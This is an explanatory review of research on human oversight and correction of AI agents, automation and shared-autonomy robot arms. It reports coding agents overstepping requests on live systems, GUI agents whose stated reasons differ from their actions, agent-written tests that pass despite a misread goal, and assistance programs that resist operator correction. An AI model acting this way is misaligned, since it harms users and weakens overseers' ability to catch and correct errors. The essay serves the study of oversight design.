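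Agents do better when they ask for missing information. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed two pieces of information from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could otherwise complete in at least one of three attempts. Its success rate fell from 100 to 38.7 percent, but was 80.6 percent when it could question a simulated user. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than deleting it, because the agent often made a confident wrong guess instead of noticing that information was missing.

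Agents vary widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work.

When an agent has to guess, it tends to do whatever is easiest. Magentic-UI consistently treated its user as a Washington resident at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, and as a non-resident at the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) similarly found that agents given no preferences took short routes and leaned toward cheap and popular options on copies of shopping and travel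 sites. Discount and bestseller badges made them explore even less, and the agents' stated reasons didn't always match their actions.

When an agent can change software systems, a wrong guess may damage something outside the task. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of each of 69 routine maintenance requests, such as deleting old branches of a code project, and only one version of each was fully explicit. With approval requests switched off, agents touched the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted. Cues that a mistake would affect shared or live systems barely reduced their readiness to act.

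### Whether users notice

When a question leaves out an important detail, the answer can be well supported and still miss what the user wanted to know. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave them to three agents that search the web and write long reports. One question concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the report shifted toward patients coughing up blood, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a user who checked only the sources would have seen no new sign of a problem. On one of the three question sets, with all the important details removed, the agents gave no sign of recognizing that anything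 was missing in 74 to 93 percent of runs.

There is less direct evidence about users. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, built Sidecar, a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user. Sixteen people made videos or small web applications, once with the panel and once without. Six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One said that without the panel, they didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface. The panel also made people aware of gaps in their prompts, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so nobody knows how many unwanted decisions the participants missed.

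### When the user's idea of a correct result changes

So far a correct result has meant one that fits what the operator wanted at the start, but several people using Magentic-UI changed what they wanted along the way. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and others changed the output format they had first requested. Three people had no reason to prefer a particular calculation until they saw that aquarium prices varied by day. One then wanted the average price, another the highest price, and the third weekend prices only.

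This makes some errors hard to classify. Wen and colleagues collected 203 pairs of first and final questions from three junior researchers who kept rewording their questions until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 pairs, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The researchers may have known some of it but left it out, and learned the rest from the first answer. A fuller first question would have fixed the omissions, but it couldn't have included what the researchers hadn't yet learned.

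Waypoints let an operator form such preferences during the work. An operator who gives only a goal may not get that chance until the job is finished, when a change of mind can mean running the whole job again. Reading a plan beforehand helps only with choices that someone can foresee, and the daily prices appeared only once the agent had reached the ticket page.

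## How operators lose track of what the machine is doing

An operator can notice an error in time and still not know how to correct it. Suppose a dispatcher plans a van's twelve deliveries by hand and puts the school early because its gate closes at nine. If a road closes, the dispatcher remembers that the school can't move but the florist can, and quickly reorders the stops. If a program had planned the route from the goal "deliver everything by noon," the dispatcher would see the same stops and the same closed road, but wouldn't know which parts of the order matter because they didn't choose it. They could work out the reasons, which takes time, or move a stop and risk reaching the school after its gate closes.

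This difficulty lengthens the understanding step of a correction. People who have only been watching automation tend to be slower and worse at taking over than people who were doing the job themselves. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this wider difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop," separates a control loop, through which a person acts on a machine, from an information loop, which keeps the person aware of what is happening. An operator with a working stop button may still lack the information to know when to press it or what to do afterwards.

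### What a person in control keeps in mind

The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which mainly concerns people who run industrial plants. Someone controlling a plant by hand keeps in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made about it, which they will need for their next actions, rather than raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from a machine doesn't have that time, and has to act on very little information.

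Operators' skills also fade. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge points out that years of watching can leave an experienced operator no better than an inexperienced one. When the plant then responds strangely, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last adjustment was clumsy.

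Watching more carefully is only a partial remedy, because even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A computer may also weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, since the operator then has no sound basis for judging its decisions.

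Bainbridge suggests that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when a less transparent method would work better. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the outcome, like the dispatcher with the machine-made route, can't trace the decisions back to where the disagreement starts.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller's goal is to keep the water in a tank at 2 meters. The plant uses 4 liters a minute, and the inlet valve can supply 10. A leak starts and grows by 0.1 liters per minute every minute. The controller keeps opening the valve further, so the level doesn't change for an hour. By then the leak has reached 6 liters a minute, the valve is fully open, and the level starts to fall. An operator watching the level would only then learn of the leak.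 An operator working the valve by hand would probably have wondered much earlier why they had to keep opening it.

Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems watch for unusual movements of this kind and fail obviously. The paper's argument rests on a few studies and on experience of real plants, so it doesn't measure how much automation slows people down. It also describes a computer aid that made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

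### Taking over after a failure

An experiment published in 1995 measured this problem. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying stored rules. The researchers varied how much of the decision the program made, from none to all. Then the program failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. Automation mainly weakened participants' understanding of what the facts meant for the task, though they still knew the basic facts. The researchers attributed this to the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. Participants who kept part of the decision for themselves lost less awareness than those who handed over all of it.

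Which steps of a task a person keeps may matter as much as how many. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people shared a control task with a computer in several different ways. They recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. So an operator who makes all the choices may still lose some ability to recover from failures if the computer carries them out.

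### A trade-off, and doubts about it

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It counted a system as more automated if the system did more of the work at a given stage or reached a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the meta-analysis calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it falls with every increase.

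| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload reported by the operator | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine work but worse recovery. The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing the action. A goal command also leaves the choice of steps to the machine. These findings don't compare goals with waypoints directly, but they suggest that a program that draws a better map for the operator threatens their understanding less than one that picks the route.

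The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the drawback. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and got p-values of 0.031 for recovery and 0.049 for situation awareness. Two-sided tests would give about 0.06 and 0.10, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the individual experiments found no loss.

Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic objection. They did not find the trade-off in realistic plant control, and they doubt that experiments on simple tasks can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. They accept the meta-analysis's selection of 18 studies as reasonable. But they think a power station differs in kind from a laboratory task, and that its behavior emerges from too many interactions to deduce from a general rule. They would rather study particular workplaces and draw design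 principles from those.

Their argument was part of a dispute that began when the human-factors researcher David Kaber questioned whether scales of automation help designers and pointed to inconsistent results between experiments. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of it could meet some of Kaber's concerns. That defense doesn't settle whether the trade-off occurs in a working plant. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, also describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies reporting a harmful change in drivers' workload and others reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

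When no effect appears in a plant, the reason is also hard to determine. Trained operators may compensate for what the automation takes away, or the effect may be too small to detect among everything else that varies in a realistic scenario. It seems reasonable to expect operators to understand less when a machine chooses the actions, but not to assume that the loss is the same size in a control room as in a laboratory task.

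### One person and four aircraft

An experiment at MIT shows how the kind of help an operator gets affects what they miss. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had 12 people each manage four simulated unmanned aircraft on bombing missions. Most had military or flying experience, and all trained for at least 90 minutes. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets, while the operator dealt with changes such as a new threat, a breakdown or an order not to strike a target. Each person ran two half-hour missions, one with 7 changes and one with 13.

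The researchers tested four kinds of decision support, with three people using each. The first group had a table of arrival times and deadlines, and the second had the same information as a colored timeline. For the third group, the computer also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested which deadlines to postpone. The fourth group had the timeline and management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action during a warning of up to 30 seconds.

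Management by exception did best on several measures. In the busier mission, its users scored significantly higher than the group with suggested postponements, but not significantly higher than the groups with the table or the plain timeline. Their aircraft also spent the least time waiting for the operator.

Mitchell and colleagues divided this waiting by cause. Sometimes the operator was already planning or entering a command for the aircraft, and sometimes they were busy with another one. But most of the waiting, 63 percent in the quieter mission and 72 percent in the busier one, happened because the operator hadn't noticed that the aircraft needed attention. The researchers took this to mean that there is an upper limit on how many aircraft one person can supervise. It also suggests that operators can take far longer to notice that an aircraft needs attention than to command it, even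 on a screen built for the purpose.

The result for situation awareness is less convincing. Mitchell and colleagues rated operators using management by exception as better at understanding the current situation, but no better at predicting what would come next. One of the two indicators of current understanding was how long aircraft sat at their targets because the operator had lost track of them. Under management by exception, the computer fired on time without any action from the operator, so the better ratings may partly reflect the automation rather than the operators' awareness. The researchers also asked participants direct questions about the situation, but dropped those scores because they were inconsistent with the ratings.

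The drawback Mitchell and colleagues report is more strikes on targets that the operator had orders to spare. They blame complacency, meaning that people left the firing to the computer without watching it closely. But the experiment produced only eight wrong strikes, seven of them in the busier mission, which is too few for much of a comparison. The differences between the four groups were nowhere near significant (p = 0.878), and the group with the table, who fired every weapon themselves, also did badly.

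The veto is still a worry because if an operator overlooks an order to spare a target, a machine that acts unless vetoed will destroy it, whereas one that waits for permission will miss its firing time. To prevent the strike, the operator has to notice the message, connect it with the right aircraft and cancel within the 30-second warning. Operators cancelled correctly on 13 occasions, but used the veto button on only 5 of them. Otherwise they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues read this as evidence that those operators understood the problem and weren't just clicking on warnings.

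The group with the suggested postponements did worst, which the researchers hadn't expected. The highlighting encouraged people to try fixing the whole schedule at once. Many kept asking for later deadlines until the last moment while other aircraft waited, although approval became less likely as a deadline approached. The chance of approval *t* seconds before a deadline was 1 − e^(−t/450), or about 74 percent at ten minutes and 12 percent at one minute. The participants didn't know the formula, but the researchers had told them to ask early.

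The timeline caused a subtler problem. People in the two groups who used it to time their own firing often stopped looking at the map. Some flew aircraft straight through threats shown on the map. Others tried to fire at the time shown on the timeline, only to find the aircraft circling the wrong target. People with the plain table had to keep comparing its times with a clock on the map screen, so they looked at the map regularly.

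### Long missions with little to do

Those missions lasted half an hour and kept people busy. Real drone missions can last 8 to 12 hours and leave the operator with almost nothing to do for long stretches. In another MIT study, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had people supervise a network of unmanned vehicles on a long mission to find, track and destroy targets, while an automated planner did most of the work.

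The operators spent most of their time distracted, and their attention declined from hour to hour. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, connect this kind of drift with the difficulty people have in understanding automation when it goes wrong. Yet Hart found that performance didn't necessarily fall. These operators did better in some respects than participants in an earlier, busier study, and worse in others. Those who paid more attention performed better, especially at tracking. Those who used the controls more were better at finding and destroying targets, but they also interfered with the automation's tracking. Giving operators more to do may therefore keep them alert but make some of their work worse.

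Good average performance is weak evidence that an operator will catch errors. An operator can be distracted for hours without harm if the machine works without help, and missing one important event will hardly change the average over a mission. Hart mentions the Northwest Airlines pilots who overshot their destination by 150 miles in 2009. The aircraft was flying normally, so they would not have noticed anything wrong from its motion.

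More reliable automation can make this worse. As automation improves, supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively, according to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on how machines explain themselves. A better machine makes fewer errors, so it may still be safer overall, but its operator will have had less practice with the errors that remain.

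### Developers and the code they didn't write

Software developers now face the dispatcher's problem in their daily work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Nearly all used agents several times a week. The researchers identified four forms of oversight: setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. (The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the neat order partly reflects the questions.)

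Developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning, and those who did usually skimmed it. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the developers watched so little because they had cut their work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. On a short task, leaving the check until the end does little harm. The interviews can't show whether the same people would watch an agent through a job lasting several hours, and Hart's bored operators give some reason to doubt that they would.

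Intervening during a run didn't always help developers. One found that an agent failed to recover even after being given the right information partway through, so the only reliable correction was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. This kind of correction may take a whole new run to take effect, even if starting it takes only a second.

When developers reviewed finished code, they again didn't know the reasons behind it. One wanted to make a very small change, such as a font size, and spent quite a while trying to understand the code first because they hadn't written it. Another compared reading the code to reading someone else's handwriting. If developers ask the agent for the repair, they don't have to find the right line themselves, but the agent may change other things too, so they felt they had to review everything again after each attempt.

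Not all the developers accepted this loss of understanding. One read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on the developer knowing exactly how the code behaved. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a quick prototype. Developers also relied on the agent most where they were least able to check its work. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the lines "looked legit."

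These interviews show what experienced users do when they don't have time for a full review. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, and many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The interviews can't be used to estimate how common each habit is, because all 17 participants were heavy users and 12 worked for the same company as the researchers.

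### What passing tests leave out

A software test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Tests are a sensible place to start because they take less time to review than code, and a failure points the developer toward the faulty part. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people could guarantee tests that captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code.

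An agent's own tests may not show an operator that it has misread a goal. In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to write a function that refunds returned orders, along with tests for it. The agent takes "refund the order" to mean paying back the list price. It writes three tests with full-price orders, and all three pass. But a customer who bought a $50 coat for $40 with a discount code will get $50 back. More tests from the same agent might not help, because a test for a discounted order would probably repeat the misreading and expect a $50 refund too.

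Suppose the function also writes each customer's card number to a log file. No test checks the log, so the tests miss this problem either way. Developers in the interviews said they normally keep security, performance and ease of maintenance in mind without being told to. Typing the line that saves the card number might remind a developer of security, much as placing waypoints might reveal the drain in the grid example. Without that reminder, a constraint left out of the request can easily be left out of the tests too.

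Even with a perfect set of tests, the developer would not know why the agent wrote the code the way it did. If an accountant reports that refunds are too high, the developer knows what is wrong with the result. They still have to find where the function gets its price, and work out whether the agent chose the list price by mistake or because another part of the shop depends on it.

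## Correcting a robot that infers the operator's goal

A developer who finds that refunds are too high can tell the coding agent in words. Someone steering a robot arm under shared autonomy usually has only a joystick, and a program must interpret each push. So even if the operator notices an error at once and pushes in the correct direction, the arm may keep moving toward the wrong object.

### From a push to a movement

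A shared-autonomy program repeatedly reads the operator's input, updates a probability for each goal the operator might have, calculates a movement that would help, and combines that movement with the operator's own. The system in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) does this 50 times a second.

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. If *u* is the latest input and *g* is one of the candidate goals, then

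new p(g) = p(u | g) × old p(g) ÷ Σ [p(u | g′) × old p(g′)]

The sum runs over all the candidates, so the new probabilities add up to 1. The term p(u | g) measures how likely someone who wanted *g* would be to give this input from the arm's present position. Javdani and colleagues calculate it from costs:

p(u | g) = e^(V − Q)

V is the cost of reaching the goal by the best route from the arm's current position, and Q is the cost of making the operator's push and then taking the best route. If the operator wants the cup, a push straight toward it follows the best route, so Q equals V. If the operator wants the bottle, the same push moves the arm off the best route, so Q is greater than V and the bottle becomes less probable. One bad push never rules out a goal, which is sensible because people steer imperfectly.

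The program counts only the joystick inputs as evidence of the operator's goal. If it also counted the arm's movement, its own help in moving the arm toward the cup would raise the probability it assigns to the cup, without any new evidence from the operator.

For the last step, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave what has become the usual rule:

movement = (1 − α)U + αP

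The robot's movement combines the operator's input, U, with the movement the program proposes, P. The program's share of control, α, ranges from 0 to 1. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on how good the program's prediction of the operator's goal is. They call the help timid if α stays small even when the program is confident, and aggressive if α is large even when the prediction is doubtful.

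*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that a safe input from the operator and a safe input from the program can combine into an unsafe path. If the operator steers left around a pillar and the program steers right, averaging the two inputs sends the robot toward the pillar.

### Pushing against the help

Suppose a red cup stands to the left of the arm and a blue cup to the right. The operator wants the blue one, but the program has settled on the red one and holds 80 percent of the control. The operator pushes right as hard as the joystick allows. Counting movement to the left as positive, the arm's speed is

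0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

The operator's push has slowed the arm, but it still moves toward the red cup at 60 percent of full speed. With equal shares the arm would stand still, so the operator can reverse it only if the program's share falls below half.

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, outside some contrived cases, an operator can always find an input that moves a robot that blends the operator's commands with its own out of a position where it has stopped. But the arm in this example is moving the wrong way, not stopped, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the operator can get it to the blue cup.

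So the operator's push has to change the program's prediction as well as the arm's movement. Suppose the program gives odds of 9 to 1 that the operator wants the red cup rather than the blue one, and someone who wants the blue cup is three times as likely to push right as someone who wants the red cup. By Bayes' rule, each push to the right then triples the odds for the blue cup.

| Pushes to the right | Odds, red to blue | Probability of the blue cup |
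|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 to 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 9 to 27 | 75% |

The operator needs three pushes to reach 75 percent, and the program doesn't favor the blue cup until the third. If each push lasts a second, the arm's full speed is 5 centimeters per second, and the program keeps its 80 percent share for the first two pushes, the arm travels 6 centimeters toward the red cup before the program starts helping the operator reach the blue one. Within the correction window, the operator notices the error, understands it and gives the command in good time, and all the delay comes from the command taking effect.

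Starting from even odds, two careless pushes to the left would have been enough to create the 9-to-1 odds. The rule gives old pushes as much weight as new ones because it assumes that the goal never changes. An operator who wanted the red cup and then changed their mind has to outweigh their earlier pushes with new ones.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Conventional blending predicts one goal and then helps with it, so it does little until the prediction is fairly certain. Javdani and colleagues wanted the program to help earlier. Their method looks for the movement *a* with the lowest expected cost across all the candidates:

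choose *a* to minimize Σ p(g) × Q_g(x, u, a)

Here Q_g is the cost of reaching goal *g* from the arm's position *x*, given the operator's input *u* and the program's movement *a*. If both cups are ahead, moving forward lowers the cost for either, so the program moves forward even when it gives each cup a 50% probability. If the hand is directly between the cups, no movement helps with both, and the program waits for the operator to show a preference. The calculation treats the uncertainty as if it would disappear at the next step. This makes it fast enough to use, but the program therefore never moves the arm just to find out what the operator wants. A movement that serves both goals should also be easy to correct, because the operator has nothing to undo.

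Javdani and colleagues first compared this method with conventional blending on an easy task. Ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the new method (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they felt less in control (p = 0.007). Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method). With so few people, this preference for blending wasn't statistically significant. One participant admitted being a little faster with the new method but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own."

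The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked the new method let it do most of the task and pushed only to steer it toward the object they wanted. People who preferred blending often pushed against the program's help, apparently because it was taking a route they wouldn't have chosen.

In the second, harder task, people used a robot arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. Their joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people and analyzed results from 22. Each person tried direct control, blending, the new method and full autonomy, in which the program chose the bite.

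This time people succeeded more often and finished faster with the new method than with direct control or blending. Eight of the 22 never had to switch modes when using it. Blending was no faster than direct control, because the program couldn't identify the goal for 69 percent of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level it needed to help. By then people had already done the difficult part, which was turning the fork to point downward. People liked the new method more than blending and ranked it higher, although they again felt less in control with each increase in help.

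The difference between the two tasks fits the earlier findings of Dragan and Srinivasa, whose eight participants preferred aggressive help on hard tasks but disagreed about it on easy ones. On easy tasks, some valued the small gain in speed while others wanted to stay in charge, according to *Assistive Teleoperation*, a summary of that study. Javdani and colleagues' two experiments also had different participants, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the program's share of control should depend on the situation and even on the user.

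In the feeding task, the camera sometimes got a bite's location slightly wrong. When people tried to adjust the fork, the new method kept pulling it back to the wrong spot. A better guess about the goal wouldn't have fixed this, because the program had already identified the correct bite. Its confidence in that goal made the small error harder to correct. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting this kind of struggle and reducing the help.

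People may also misjudge where an error comes from. Five of the eight people who failed to spear a bite under full autonomy commented on the algorithm's failure. But when people had some control, under either form of shared autonomy, they didn't blame the system for its mistaken alignments. An operator who doesn't realize that the program is pulling the fork off target has less reason to resist it or switch it off.

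### Operators learn to push differently

The method of Javdani and colleagues assumes that people steer as if they had no help. Aronson and Short tested this assumption in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024) by giving people help that aimed at the wrong places. They set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passersby to use it to pick up one of two cups of candy. The assistance program's three goals were empty points around the cups, so it always pulled the arm away from what people wanted.

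When they shared control equally with the robot, the 30 participants picked up a cup in 42 of 120 attempts, or 35 percent. The 16 who had succeeded at most once in four attempts then tried again with 80 percent of the control and the robot at half speed, and succeeded in 61 of 64. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of control, speed and practice, but it shows that people can overcome a robot's persistent wrong help when they have enough control and time.

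Several participants found positions where the pulls balanced and let the arm hover there before lowering it. Others pushed the joystick around first to see how the arm responded. These are sensible ways to handle an unfamiliar machine, but they can mislead a program that infers goals. An exploratory push isn't aimed at any object, and someone who aims to the right of a cup to cancel a pull to the left may seem to want an object on the right.

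In a simpler computer game in the same paper, the program sometimes did all the steering and used people's key presses only to guess their target. Ten of the 24 players described pressing keys more or less at random. Their key presses then carried almost no information about their target, but the program still used them to guess it.

Some designers want the operator to adapt to the robot. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that guides people toward a more effective strategy, sometimes against their preference, while trying to keep their trust. This could help when the robot's strategy is better, but it carries a risk for correction because an operator who has given up resisting can produce the same input as one who agrees.

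### What one push can mean

A robot arm might reach for a mug by passing over an open laptop, and the operator might push the arm to the right. They may want a glass on that side instead, which would be a new goal. They may still want the mug but want the arm to approach it from the right, by the handle. Or they may not want the arm above the laptop, a constraint they never mentioned.

The arm should respond differently to the push under each explanation: continue to the glass, return to the mug from the right, or return to the mug while avoiding the laptop, even if the laptop is somewhere else tomorrow. But the push is about equally likely under all three explanations, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities almost unchanged.

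The operator's next movements can help show which object they want. Someone who wants the glass will probably keep pushing once the arm has cleared the laptop, and someone who wants the mug will let go or steer back. It may still be impossible to tell a preferred route from a missing constraint until someone moves the laptop. A program that lists only objects as explanations can't represent either, so it has to count the push as evidence for the glass. If its estimated probability for the glass gets high enough, it will start helping the operator toward the glass even though they wanted the mug.

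The operator could settle the matter quickly by saying "keep away from the laptop" to state the constraint, or "the glass, please" to state the goal. But Javdani and colleagues note that people often choose from a continuous range, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite to cut, and can't specify their choice precisely in words. Many of the disabled people these arms are designed for can't use spoken commands at all. Pushing the arm also gets it away from the laptop faster than speaking does, even if the operator then has to explain the push.

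### When the right goal isn't on the list

Bayes' rule compares the candidate goals only with one another, so the program can become almost certain of a goal that explains the operator's behavior very poorly. Suppose the program lists only the red and blue cups, but the operator wants a spoon. The operator's first push fits both cups badly, with p(u | g) equal to 0.02 for the red cup and 0.001 for the blue. The push is still 20 times as likely if the goal is the red cup, so from even odds the red cup's probability rises to 95 percent. After a second such push, it is 99.75 percent.

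Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) produced this failure with a simulated arm in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*. They moved the arm along an ideal path to a goal missing from the program's list. The program quickly raised the probability of one wrong goal to 1, and a blending rule based on that probability would have cut the operator's share of control to 0.

In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), eighteen people used a real robot arm to grasp an object behind and between two others, while the program knew only about the two in front. People did significantly better without the program's help. They rated their frustration at 5.28 out of 7 with the help and 1.61 without it, and nobody preferred the help. One participant complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" as the arm alternated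 between the two wrong objects.

Belsare and colleagues had limited the program's share to 80 percent, and they credit this limit with letting people win the struggle. The earlier calculation shows that the limit alone wouldn't be enough against a direct pull. But in their system, agreement between the operator and the program counts toward the program's confidence:

confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

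Agreement runs from 1 for a push in the program's direction to −1 for a push directly against it. When the arm is right beside a wrong object, the distance is close to zero, so resisting cuts the confidence from 1.0 to 0.4 and reduces the program's share. But moving away from one wrong object brought the arm closer to the other.

One remedy is to improve the program's list of possible goals. Belsare and colleagues put a camera on the robot's wrist and had the program build its list from the objects it detected. On the same task, frustration fell to 2.11. This works for goals the camera can detect, but the program still can't list every place where someone might want to pour water or every route they might prefer. Even with this system, three of the 18 people preferred direct control on every task.

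A program can also check whether any of its candidates explains the operator's path well enough to justify helping. Zurek and colleagues do this with a number called β, which in its simplest form is

β = tk ÷ (2 × excess cost)

The excess cost is how much the cost of the operator's path exceeds that of the best path to that goal, assuming the operator finishes as well as possible from where they are. Here *t* is the number of time steps, and *k* is the number of values needed to describe one robot action. The operator's share of control is 1/β, or 100% if β is below 1.

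In an invented case with 10 steps and seven values per action, an excess cost of 7 gives a β of 5, and the operator keeps 20 percent of the control. An excess cost of 70 gives a β of 0.5, and the operator gets full control, even if the other candidates are worse.

Zurek and colleagues tested the method with 11 people and a simulated arm. When the goal was missing from the list, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with ordinary blending, and did about as well as with no help. The participants then demonstrated each new task five times so that the program could learn it. This reduced their effort afterward, most clearly in pouring from a cup, the more complex task.

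The weakness is that clumsy steering toward a known goal can look like skillful steering toward an unknown one, so operators who steer very imprecisely might lose the robot's help just when they need it. Getting full control back may not restore much of their power to correct the arm.

Help that doesn't depend on knowing the operator's goal avoids this problem. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes earlier systems that replace the operator's input only when it would lead to an unsafe state. Such a system could keep the arm from hitting the laptop without deciding which cup the operator wants, but it wouldn't make reaching the cup easier.

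### Correcting a robot that learned its movements

Newer robots often use a learned policy, a neural network trained on examples from people to turn camera images directly into movements. These robots have no list of goals to correct, but operators can correct their movements by taking over the controls. Engineers can then use the corrections as new training data.

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, tried sharing control during these corrections instead of handing all of it to the person. The network's share of control is the product of two terms, one for how similar its movement is to the person's and one for its confidence. Both terms have the same form:

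f(w) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

*w* is the similarity, from −1 to 1, in one term and the confidence, from 0 to 1, in the other. M is the strength of the person's push, from 0 to 1. If the network is fully confident and the person pushes lightly (M = 0.1) in the direction it is already going, the network keeps about 96 percent of the control. If the person pushes with full strength in any direction, the network's target share of control falls to almost nothing.

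The controller moves halfway to the target share at each step, so control shifts gradually. Starting from full autonomy, a full push against the robot reduces the network's share to about 50 percent after one step and 25 percent after two. If the network is also pushing with full strength, the arm stops at the first step and reverses at the second. The operator who got a net movement of 0.6 toward the red cup would do much better here, because pushing harder reduces the program's control even if its inferred goal stays the same.

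Smith and colleagues compared shared control with a method that gives the person full control during a correction. When two of the researchers gave the corrections, robots trained on shared-control data had success rates at least 30 percentage points higher on two real tasks, putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag. Fourteen novices also worked faster with shared control, though the study found no difference in how they felt about the two methods. Robots improved less when trained on the novices' corrections than on the researchers'.

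These gains appear after retraining. During the task, the network's input covers only the last two or three observations. Once the person lets go, the correction affects the network mainly through the arm's new position, so the arm may head for the wrong can again. The person also can't tell from one successful correction what the network will learn. If they pushed the arm around a laptop, the new training data include the detour but not the reason for it.

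### When people step in

Designers of programs that learn from corrections often assume that people intervene only when the robot is about to make a mistake, and that leaving it alone means they approve. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, Yale University, 2025) tested these assumptions with 60 people. Each person watched a robot arm try 64 times to put colored shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm and move it at any time. Left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of attempts for half the participants and in 25 percent for the rest.

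The researchers expected people to trust the more competent robot and correct it later. The opposite happened.

| | Robot that usually failed | Robot that usually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Average time of correction, efficient motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
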